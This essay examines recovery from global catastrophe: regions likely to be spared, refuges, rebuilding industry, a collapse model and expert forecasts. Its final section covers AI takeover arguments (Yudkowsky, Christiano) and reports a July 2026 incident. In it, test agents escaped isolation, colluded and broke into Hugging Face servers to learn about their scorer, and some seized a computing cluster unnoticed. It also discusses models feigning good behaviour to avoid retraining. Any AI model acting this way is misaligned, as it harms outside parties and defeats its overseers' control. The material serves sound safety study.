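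Output can fall much further than the physical damage would suggest. Jehn and colleagues give the example of Japan in the Second World War, which lost about 30 percent of its industrial capacity but 80 percent of its production. A factory with intact machines still stops if it can't get coal or bearings. An undamaged country may also depend on things beyond its borders, such as navigation satellites, undersea cables and computer chips from Taiwan.

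| Hazard | Regions most likely to be spared | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with heavy soot | Australia, New Zealand, parts of South America | Fuel, medicines and machinery from the north |
| Very large eruption or asteroid impact | Depends on where it happens; more often the south for eruptions | Normal harvests, and imports from regions that cooled more |
| Extreme pandemic | Islands and remote areas that close in time | Vaccines, drugs and other goods from stricken countries |
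| Loss of electricity or digital systems | Smallholder farming areas; places whose grids can run by hand | Manufactured goods, long-distance communication, surplus food |

The table lists only regions that researchers have studied, and these may not be the best ones. Jehn and colleagues counted how often the literature identified each country as resilient, and added some inferences of their own. Australia came first, and only Australia, New Zealand and Japan scored well for all three groups of hazards: those that block sunlight, those that destroy infrastructure, and pandemics. But they acknowledge that much of this literature comes from a small group of researchers who concentrate on Australia and New Zealand. Hardly anyone has studied Uruguay, which has many of the same advantages.

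### New Zealand without imports

The table's last column is probably more important than it looks. If a war destroyed most of the Northern Hemisphere's industry but no bomb landed on New Zealand, then for the first few weeks people there would have more food than they could eat, because no ships would be taking milk powder and lamb to Asia.

Fuel would run short first. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its petrol and diesel. If it had enough fuel for 50 days of normal use, and farming, food transport and emergency services needed a fifth of normal use, strict rationing would make the stock last 250 days. By then, the country would need to be making its own fuel from oil crops or wood, or using far fewer machines. Without fuel to move food to the towns, people could starve despite a large food surplus. Tankers collect milk from farms every day or two, so if they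 had no diesel, farmers would have to pour most of the milk away.

Fertilizer would be less of a problem, because New Zealand makes some of its own nitrogen fertilizer and its soils may hold enough phosphorus for years or even decades. Medicines would be much harder to replace. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and a country that has never manufactured it would have to learn how before its stocks ran out.

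Spare parts would run out more gradually. A dairy factory with 200 imported parts that each last ten years on average needs about 20 new ones a year. Mechanics could make some of these and take others from factories that had closed for lack of exports, but they could not make computer chips. More of the machinery would stop each year, and people would go back to doing essential work by hand.

New Zealanders could survive all this but fail to keep an industrial society going. Without imports, New Zealand would still have its parliament, its universities and enough food, but it would gradually lose much of its production. It would be much better off than a refuge of a few hundred people. Unlike the unaffected region in the earlier examples, though, it could not send out machinery and electricians while its own economy carried on as usual. The loss of trade would affect Vanuatu less, because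 many of its people still grow their own food, but Vanuatu would also have less to offer anyone trying to rebuild a power station.

Australia would do better because it has more industry and its own coal and gas. It could trade with New Zealand, and each could make some of what the other lacked. But Jehn and colleagues think both would struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertilizer. Australia's alliance with the United States might also make it a target.

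Neither country could feed the rest of the world. If the two could together support an extra 50 million people after the largest war, that would be 1 percent of the roughly five billion without food, and many of the others might try to reach them by sea. They could help survivors elsewhere mainly by sharing knowledge. Whether anyone could rebuild industry from there would depend on what people achieved over several generations.

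Some researchers start from an industrialised country rather than an isolated one. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself without crops, fishing or trade by scaling up other ways of making food before its stores ran out. The paper treats a loss this complete as very unlikely and uses it as a worst case. It focuses on the United States because the country has unusually large food stocks for its population and makes such a wide range of goods that it might keep most of its industry running on its own. But the United States also has nuclear weapons and would be a main target in a nuclear war. Few places are both remote and able to make nearly everything they need, since countries usually industrialise by trading with their neighbours.

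### Built refuges

If no existing region is certain to escape a global catastrophe, people could build a refuge that would. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) examined what such a refuge would need to keep a small population alive and let it rebuild afterwards. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, the refuge should be isolated from the catastrophe and kept secret so that desperate outsiders don't reach it. It should also be self-sufficient and permanently occupied, since there may be no time to reach it once the disaster starts. The most ambitious designs would need nothing from the Earth's surface and could be underground, under the sea or in space.

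In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) doubts that new refuges would add much. A refuge makes the difference only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover when nobody outside could. If the chance of a catastrophe in a century were 1 percent, the chance that the refuge survived it 50 percent, and the chance that recovery then depended on the refuge 1 percent, the refuge would make the difference in one century out of 20,000.

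The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet. Some catastrophes would leave so many people alive that a refuge would be irrelevant. Others, such as an attack by a runaway AI, would probably kill the people in the refuge too, however remote it was. Beckstead found only two proposed disasters in which a refuge might plausibly hold the only survivors: a disease engineered to kill everyone, and a bomb designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt worldwide. He doubted that even these would kill everyone outside the refuge.

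Many people already live in something like a refuge. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population, plus a million extra places. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 peoples live with hardly any outside contact and know how to survive without modern technology. Beckstead thinks the kind of disaster that refuges could help with would be very unlikely to kill all of these people.

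Some of these groups would not last long enough, however. The Swiss shelters hold about four and a half months of food, but a nuclear winter would reduce harvests for years. Isolated peoples often have little immunity to common diseases, so any infection that reached them would be very dangerous. They could ensure that humanity survived, but they could not pass on how to make steel or antibiotics. A refuge full of engineers and doctors might therefore be valuable even if it were small. Beckstead also thinks a refuge might be useful, because its people would be isolated and could work together from the start, although it would add almost nothing to the world's stock of people, food or skills.

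For anyone who cares mainly about future generations, even a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving civilization could justify spending a lot of money. But the same money might do more in a place that already has people, farms and hospitals. A country of five million that learned to make its own insulin and diesel would preserve far more skills than a bunker for 100 people, and the preparations would also help in smaller emergencies.

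Jehn and colleagues reach a similar view in their 2026 proposals. They report that most countries spend little or nothing on preparing for global catastrophes. They want governments to include such catastrophes in their national risk lists, store food, fuel and medicines, plan for rationing, and keep a way to run the electricity grid by hand. They also want backup communications, such as shortwave radio networks, because restarting a grid requires people in different places to talk to each other.

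Their most important proposal may be that governments agree in advance on how to keep trading after a catastrophe, since every region that might be spared relies on imports. But a government with hungry citizens will be tempted to ban food exports even if it has signed such an agreement. Two countries would be more likely to keep the agreement if each supplied something the other could not do without, as Australia and New Zealand might with fuel and food.

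## Whether survivors could rebuild without outside help

If a catastrophe destroyed every industrial region, nobody could send the survivors machinery, fuel or medicine, so they would have to rebuild with what they could find nearby. Davies thinks some kind of civilization would revive after a worldwide collapse, but almost certainly not an advanced industrial one.

Davies takes his reason from the American geochemist Harrison Brown. People have already used up the richest ores and the most accessible fuels. This causes little trouble now because companies have the advanced machines and the large amounts of energy needed to drill deeper or process poorer ore. Survivors who had lost both could not reach the remaining deposits, which they would need to get the machines and energy back. Davies compares them to someone who breaks each rung of a ladder while climbing it, then falls and has no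 lower rungs left to climb.

Most of the metal that people have mined still exists in buildings, vehicles and pipes, but the coal they have burned is gone.

### Metals, fuel and chemicals

In *The Knowledge* (2014), the British scientist Lewis Dartnell worked out how survivors of a global catastrophe might rebuild. In 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher whom Dartnell supervised, drafted a summary of the book and added her own research. She posted the draft more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

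Metals look like the smallest problem. Survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities, which takes much less fuel than smelting ore. If the world has about four tonnes of steel in use for each person, and one person in a hundred survived, each survivor would inherit about 400 tonnes. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and other people have since done the same. They could all buy food while they worked, but they showed that the tools can be made from very simple materials.

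Fuel is a harder problem. Rodriguez points out that the largest coal mine in the world, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so she thinks survivors could get at the coal without advanced technology. But the mine relies on enormous machines, so its output doesn't measure how much coal survivors could reach with shovels and simple pumps.

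The philosopher William MacAskill is more worried about coal, according to a summary of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the video channel A Happier World. Easily reached coal is disappearing fast, and without it a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialize. The video gives this as an extra reason to close coal power stations quickly, since survivors could use any coal left near the surface.

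Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter, and the trees grow back. But if a hectare of managed woodland yields about a tonne of charcoal a year, replacing the 50 million tons of coal that Britain mined in 1850 would take about 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. Survivors on a nearly empty planet would have far more woodland per person than the British did, so the shortage might slow industry without preventing it. Each furnace would still need a forest nearby, because carting wood long distances takes a lot of labour.

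Wind and water can supply electricity. Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would light a village and run its pumps, but it is only a little over half of the energy that supports one average American. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators and other scavenged parts, so people can build generators without a factory. Producing the intense heat needed to make steel, brick and cement on a large scale would be much harder.

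For most other materials, survivors could make an easy start and would meet the difficulty later. The table draws on Rodriguez's account.

| Need | What survivors could start with | The harder step |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer | Manure, wood ash and crushed bones | Mining phosphate and treating it with sulphuric acid |
| Sulphuric acid | Pyrite, a common mineral | More difficult chemistry, since people have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur |
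| Tyres | Stockpiles and abandoned vehicles | Getting raw rubber from the tropics and hardening it with sulphur |
| Precise machines | Long metal screws from old lathes | Cutting such a screw from scratch, which took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement the first time |
| Medicine | Boiled water, soap, and sugar and salt in water for dehydration | Extracting and refining penicillin |

Brown's argument therefore seems too strong for metals and simple machinery. It is most plausible for cheap heat, which nearly everything else in heavy industry depends on. Products that need materials from several continents would also have to wait for long-distance trade to resume. Computer chips would probably take the longest.

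### What survivors would still know

James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the first nuclear test in 1945, and when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. After the war he asked Harvard's chief librarian about preserving a record of civilization on microfilm. In *The Precipice* (2020), which Rodriguez quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that they considered copying the 500,000 most important volumes and burying about ten sets around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because they feared causing a panic and partly because the libraries in university towns that no bomb hit would probably survive.

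Enough libraries would probably survive to help people rebuild. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. Damp would ruin many of the books within decades, but she finds about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books in those regions could last for centuries. Survivors who relearned just germ theory and crop rotation from them would be well ahead of anyone in the Middle Ages.

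Books are less useful for skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery or glassblowing. Small populations also tend to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it. People on the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes, which left them stranded for generations. Having an example to copy may not help either. Rodriguez notes that Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome.

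A more basic doubt is whether people would industrialize again at all. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so it can hardly depend on rare luck, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that Rome or Song-dynasty China nearly had one and that bad luck stopped them. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged inventors. We can't tell from this single case which view is right, because British methods spread before any other region had time to invent its own.

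Survivors would know that engines and power stations can work and would have broken ones to take apart, which would give them one advantage over people in eighteenth-century Britain. But engines might not be worth building if labour were cheap and fuel scarce, as might well happen after a collapse. A landowner could then sensibly prefer to hire more workers.

### Eighty million people

If a catastrophe killed 99 percent of eight billion people, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, according to A Happier World. That may be enough people to rebuild, since Great Britain had about ten million in 1800, when it was already industrializing. But the British could travel to each other's workshops and import cotton from other continents, which the survivors might not be able to do.

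If one person in 100,000 has a specialised skill, such as making bearings or refining a drug, about 800 people with that skill would survive worldwide. A community of 10,000 survivors would have roughly a 10 percent chance of including one of them. If a factory needed ten specialists, each with a different skill this rare, hardly any of the 8,000 communities of that size would have all ten. About 800 of each would still be alive worldwide, so the survivors' main problem would be finding these specialists and feeding them.

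Radio could help survivors find each other. Prisoners of war in the 1940s built receivers from razor blades, pencils and cigarette-pack foil. But somebody would have to transmit, and a specialist who heard the call might be a thousand miles away without a working car. A community that wanted the specialist's help would also need food to spare. In the first years, nearly everyone who could farm would probably have to do so. Rodriguez thinks survivors could eventually farm well enough for one farm worker to support five other people, about the level Britain reached after its agricultural revolution.

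The population would take a long time to grow back. If it grew 1 percent a year, 80 million people would take about 230 years to reach 800 million, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century.

Extinction is much less likely than a long period of poverty. In a 2020 essay, Rodriguez estimated how likely various losses were to lead to human extinction within about a generation. She thinks 100 to 1,000 people would have enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth.

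| People killed at first | Survivors of the initial catastrophe | Rodriguez's judgement on extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with buildings and climate undamaged | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90%, with heavy damage and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99%, with heavy damage and a nuclear winter | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Many more people would die after the initial catastrophe. Even in the first case, if the world's food, water and power systems failed, Rodriguez expects only tens of millions to survive indefinitely. Supplies in shops and warehouses would keep some people alive for one to ten years, during which they would have to learn to farm, hunt or fish. It helps that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Local knowledge also matters a great deal. In the nineteenth century, the more than 100 fit and well-supplied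 explorers of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

Rodriguez is confident mainly because the survivors would be scattered. If 80 million people lived in 8,000 separate communities, and each community had a 99 percent chance of dying out, about 80 communities would survive on average, and the chance of losing all of them would be practically zero. This assumes that the communities die out independently. A shared shock, such as a second engineered disease, would weaken that protection, just as it did for the ten regions.

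Rodriguez acknowledges this limitation but finds it hard to imagine a disaster that affects every region equally. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 8,000 and 80,000.

Survivors scattered across eight thousand isolated villages are very unlikely to all die out, but their isolation also makes them unlikely to build something like a steelworks. They would need contact to share their skills, and Rodriguez thinks fear of infection might keep them apart.

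### How likely recovery is

In her later draft, Rodriguez puts the chance that humanity would regain technological civilization between 97 and 99.99 percent. She assumes the worst plausible starting point short of extinction, in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering.

She first estimates how long it might take to get from farming to industry if history ran again. Her main estimate is 10,000 years, and her pessimistic one, which assumes Britain was very lucky, is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster survivors would be than their ancestors.

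| What would change the speed | Rodriguez's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover materials and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years in the main case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one. Finally, she works out how likely people are to avoid natural extinction for that long. She uses a limit of one in 870,000 on the yearly risk, which Ord and two colleagues derived from how long the genus *Homo* has existed.

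Rodriguez calls the largest multiplier, the one for institutions and values, very speculative. Without it, survivors would recover at between half and nine times the speed at which their ancestors developed, and the longest recovery time would rise to about 165,000 years. The chance of avoiding natural extinction over that period would still be about 83 percent, because the annual risk is only one in 870,000.

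The high probability comes mostly from the low rate of natural extinction. Rodriguez's findings on coal, scrap and libraries affect her estimate of how long recovery takes, but they hardly change the final figure. She also assumes that people who avoid extinction will eventually industrialize, which Brown and Davies deny. If Davies is right that the early steps to industry are no longer possible, people could live for a million years without steel, and her calculation would still count them as recovered.

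The result is more sensitive to the extinction rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 200,000 years, and this shorter record gives a higher upper limit of one in 14,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of recovery in Rodriguez's table is 32 to 93 percent in the pessimistic case, and a recovery that took the full 33,000 years would succeed only about 9 percent of the time. The lower rate seems the better estimate, since earlier human species faced much the same volcanoes and asteroids. But both rates leave out wars and engineered diseases, which might be a greater danger to survivors who had found old weapons or laboratory samples.

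Rodriguez became less optimistic after writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years, and if it made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, people might stay poor for much of that time.

MacAskill thinks survivors would probably recover from the loss of 99 percent of the population, though it could take centuries. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, came to a similar view in a chapter of Centeno's collection *How worlds collapse* (2023). In a comment on a video from A Happier World, Belfield writes that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out.

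Their agreement is less reassuring because they did not work independently. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez, who drew heavily on conversations with him and Belfield, and MacAskill advised her on the larger project. If one of them made a mistake about coal, the others could easily have repeated it. They also disagree about how easily the world would collapse. Rodriguez reports that Dartnell and several academics at Princeton think losing half the population, or even less, would probably cause a collapse, but she expects four billion survivors to keep power and water running in at least some places.

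Few other people have looked at the question. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that later employed Rodriguez, says that no university has a department that studies it. Governments also have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country probably no longer exists.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled recovery differently in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulating ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years and running each one 200 times. They study how to detect alien civilizations, and wanted to know how much of the time a civilization is active because astronomers might miss one that keeps collapsing.

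In each active year, a society's technology T grows by a fixed amount r and its stock of resources R shrinks by a fixed amount d:

T → T + r

R → R − d

The society collapses when its resources run out or when a random disaster strikes, which is equally likely every year. Its technology then falls to a fraction c of its previous level, and its resources fall to zero. After a fixed number of years, the resources return to a fraction f of the original stock, and the society starts again.

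In the "Living with the Land" scenario, a society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years, recovers 10 percent of its original stock, and uses that up in 24 years. Over 1,000 years, it is active about 38 percent of the time, the lowest share of any scenario. In seven of the ten scenarios, society collapsed in every run. Two never collapsed, because the researchers set both their resource use and their risk of disaster to zero.

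Blanco and colleagues found that resource use and the fraction of resources that returns after a collapse usually had the largest effects. In "Living with the Land", if 80 percent of the stock came back instead of 10 percent, the society would be active about 70 percent of the time. The fraction of technology that survives a collapse had a negligible effect, and the researchers left it out of their comparison.

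In the model, a society that kept 1 percent of its technology would collapse and recover in exactly the same years as one that kept 99 percent. Technology (T) does not appear in the rule for resources, and it does not affect the chance of disaster or the length of the dormant period. The researchers also count a society as active whenever it has resources left, whatever its technology. The equations guarantee the result, so it is not evidence that it doesn't matter whether real survivors keep their technology.

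Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that better technology gives people access to more resources, and suggest adding this link in later work. Adding it could change the result completely, because if survivors needed a minimum level of technology to reach the remaining ores and fuels, as Brown argued, a society that fell below that level might never recover.

Their discussion also gives surviving knowledge more importance than their equations do. They say that preserving knowledge and technology, through seed vaults and guides such as Dartnell's, for example, raises f, the fraction of resources that returns. So knowledge has no effect in the model when they count it as technology, but a large one when they count it as part of the resources.

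The simulation cannot show whether survivors would rebuild, because every society in it that collapses starts again after a fixed delay. Blanco and colleagues also state that the numbers they chose for how societies collapse and recover do not come from observation. They describe "Living with the Land" as a low-impact society but gave it the fastest resource use of all ten, which is much of the reason it did so badly.

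### What forecasters expected

Forecasts are a different kind of evidence because forecasters can weigh considerations that nobody knows how to model. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Clancy used to estimate the dangers of faster science, brought together 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half experts on the risks in question. They answered 59 questions, first alone, then after discussion within their own group, and again after debating with the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on it.

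| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Any other pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% |

The experts' figures on these questions are two to three times as high as the superforecasters'. The gap is far wider for extinction, at 140-fold in Clancy's estimates.

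The forecasts don't show that the experts have much less faith in recovery. An expert who thinks an engineered disease could kill everyone directly, leaving nobody to rebuild, would give a high figure for extinction. So would one who expects some people to survive at first but later die out. Someone could also put extinction close to zero and still expect the survivors to remain poor farmers forever.

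The questions in the table also start at a fairly low level of harm. A disease that killed 1 percent of people would kill about 80 million, but nearly eight billion would remain, with little to rebuild. Recovery without outside help becomes a serious question only when most people have died or most industry has stopped. Learning what forecasters think about that would require asking them directly, for example, how likely 80 million survivors would be to make steel again within 500 years.

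The tournament rewarded accuracy only on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030. On some other questions, it rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers, which encourages them to understand each other but not necessarily to be right. No prize could reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive it.

### What kind of society would return

Belfield thinks that whether civilization recovers matters less than which ethical and political systems dominate afterwards, since they could be much worse than today's. This is a serious problem for Rodriguez's estimate, because her largest multiplier depends on the assumption that useful institutions and values survive. Survivors might keep the scientific method but stop holding elections, or the communities with the most ruthless leaders might do best in the first hard years. Industry could recover under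 a permanent tyranny, but humanity might still have lost most of what it could have achieved.

Rodriguez also considers whether survivors would refuse to rebuild, perhaps because they blamed technology for the disaster. She finds this implausible, because every group would have to refuse for thousands of years. A group that went back to making engines and fertilizer would soon be richer and stronger than its neighbours. The same reasoning is somewhat worrying, though, because a group that rebuilt weapons first would also have an advantage.

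A recovered society might also run into the danger that destroyed the previous one. Suppose an industrial civilization has a 50 percent chance of getting past its dangers for good, and otherwise collapses. If people had a 90 percent chance of rebuilding after every collapse, and each new attempt was independent of the last, humanity would have about a 91 percent chance of eventually succeeding. If the chance of rebuilding was 90 percent after the first collapse but halved with each later one, because people had used up more of the coal, the chance of success would be about 78 percent. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or even a few, but she is much less sure about many recoveries.

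However, the attempts may not be independent. The 50 percent could mean that nobody knows whether any civilization can survive a certain invention. If none can, rebuilding only leads survivors back to the same invention. The overall chance of success would therefore stay at 50 percent however many times they try.

Unless the invention is certain to be fatal, survivors would have an advantage over today's inventors because they would know how the first worldwide trial went wrong. A rebuilt civilization would be a second trial in which they could use that knowledge. A warning would have to last for centuries, though, and reach people who might no longer read the language it was written in. Blanco and colleagues point to work on marking nuclear waste sites for people in the distant future. A warning about an invention might be harder to write, because explaining the danger clearly enough could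 also teach readers how to make the invention.

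## Whether advanced AI allows only one try

People can rebuild after a catastrophe and learn from it only if some of them are left alive and free to act. Some AI researchers expect that a failure of advanced AI would leave nobody in that position. They think the first AI system able to take over the world will do so if its developers have made a serious mistake, and that nobody will get a chance to correct the mistake.

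Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. "Alignment" means making such a system act as people intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

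### The first critical try

Developers can safely test an alignment method only on a system too weak to take over. The method then has to work on the first system that is strong enough, and if it fails there, everyone dies. Yudkowsky calls that first use the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it. He would expect ordinary science to solve alignment if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also sets a low bar for success, since he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

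He also thinks there is a time limit. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, so he guesses that two years after the first group can build a system able to destroy the world, five more groups will be able to. A careful leader who refuses to build one therefore only delays the problem.

The argument needs three premises. The first is that there is a fairly sharp threshold below which failures are mild enough to study and above which a failure is fatal. The second is that systems behave differently above the threshold, in ways that tests below it do not reveal. The third is that a failure above it is irreversible. If behaviour carried over reliably from weak systems to strong ones, a single try would be enough, as it is for a bridge that engineers understand well.

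Yudkowsky expects AI to pass through the human level without slowing down. He cites AlphaZero, a program that overtook all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. This shows that human ability is not a natural limit, but Go is an unusually easy case. Unlike anyone trying to take over the world, the program could practise in a huge number of games using few resources, and the rules always determined who had won.

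Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting behaviour to change are more persuasive. A system that has no chance of overpowering its developers gains nothing by trying, so it may first try only once it could succeed. A system might also behave well because it has worked out that its developers would otherwise retrain it. For lack of better information, he suggests assuming that this kind of deception appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, which would mean that around half of them first appear after it. This is a guess, because the full list of problems is unknown.

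There is some evidence that behaviour changes as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Its earlier models stopped when they met a barrier in their test environment, but the new one often kept looking for ways around it. OpenAI's staff saw this during internal use and could respond to it, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on changes that nobody sees until a system is strong enough to take over.

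### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and he thinks a takeover could well look like a sudden coup. But he thinks people can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then, and he complains that Yudkowsky often conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand.

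Even with exactly one critical try, the chance of disaster depends on how many alignment problems first appear above the threshold. Suppose ten do, and each has a 10 percent chance of being fatal. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If researchers manage to produce eight of those ten in weaker systems and fix them, only two remain and the chance falls to 19 percent.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately produce some problems early. He doubts that they would foresee all the important ones, or that a fix found in a weak system would still work in a strong one. Partial tests usually have this weakness, because people design them around the dangers they have thought of. Christiano thinks researchers can study at least deception in advance. He argues that solving it would let them see the later problems and work on those, and that if they fail, the later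 problems hardly matter because the deception will be fatal anyway.

Christiano also expects no big jump from weak systems to strong ones, because developers train their systems continuously as capability rises. Training rewards impressive results, so it should weed out any system that hides what it can do. Before a system can design molecular machines, there should be one that does something slightly less impressive. But a gradual rise does not remove the critical point, just as a bridge can carry slightly heavier lorries every day until it collapses. Engineers who measure the bridge's cracks will usually get some warning, and the dispute is largely about whether AI systems will show similar warning signs.

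Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, and that nothing will therefore force them to solve it before it is too late. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. *AGI Ruin* is more pessimistic about both difficulties. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* leans towards Yudkowsky's side and is mostly critical of Christiano, but expresses significant uncertainty on many of the points.

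### One system or many

Yudkowsky usually describes a single system that quickly becomes strong enough to beat everyone. Christiano thinks this would happen if somebody were magically handed an extremely powerful AI, but that real development will go differently. He expects that by the time one system could overpower humanity with exotic technology, other systems would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have enormously sped up human research, including research on alignment. He also thinks people could check the AI systems' ideas, since in most fields verifying a solution is much easier than finding one. He expects governments to react strongly to any company that tried to take over the world in secret.

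If people cannot tell a good alignment method from a bad one, they also can't tell whether an AI system has given them a good one. The help might also come too late, because the period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous could be short. Christiano himself wrote that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years. He may have become less confident of a gradual rise since then. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), he recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40 percent. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The figure is second-hand, and a takeoff that was fast by this standard might still produce many systems to learn from.

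Having many developers also means having many critical tries. If five companies each build a system able to take over, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 41 percent. Christiano hopes that the first aligned systems would make later attempts safer, for example by taking up the resources that a hostile system would need to grow. Yudkowsky thinks that only something drastic could stop the other groups, such as destroying the world's AI chips, and that any system able to do that would itself be dangerous. (He gives this as an indication of the power required and says that he doesn't advocate it.)

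Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki describe the race between AI and its overseers with a simple formula. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t, C_control for people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them, and G for the gap. If AI improves faster than control, the gap widens. They point out that a widening gap may still be safe and that a constant one may already be dangerous. Nobody has units in which to measure either quantity, so the formula cannot locate Yudkowsky's threshold. It does show what Christiano is counting on, which is that AI will raise the second quantity along with the first.

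### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, without anyone telling them to. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running programs.) The failure did not come close to killing anyone, and people got an unusually detailed look at it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI also let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,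 2026) reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that had mistakenly been made impossible.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had done it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

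Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One stopped because of this doubt, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to prevent the transfer of private data.

The attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when an alarm led it to agents that had gained control of one of its computing clusters. It connected them to the attack a day later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had.

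OpenAI then quarantined the research model that had driven most of the attack. The company said in August that it had also stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also paused part of its training. In mid-August its largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

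### A useful warning or a missed one

The hopeful reading is that this was the kind of failure Christiano expected. A system too weak to take over misbehaved visibly, another company stopped it, and the developer changed its methods. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during any training or testing that gives them access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. That estimate may make the monitoring look somewhat better than it is, because the company used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

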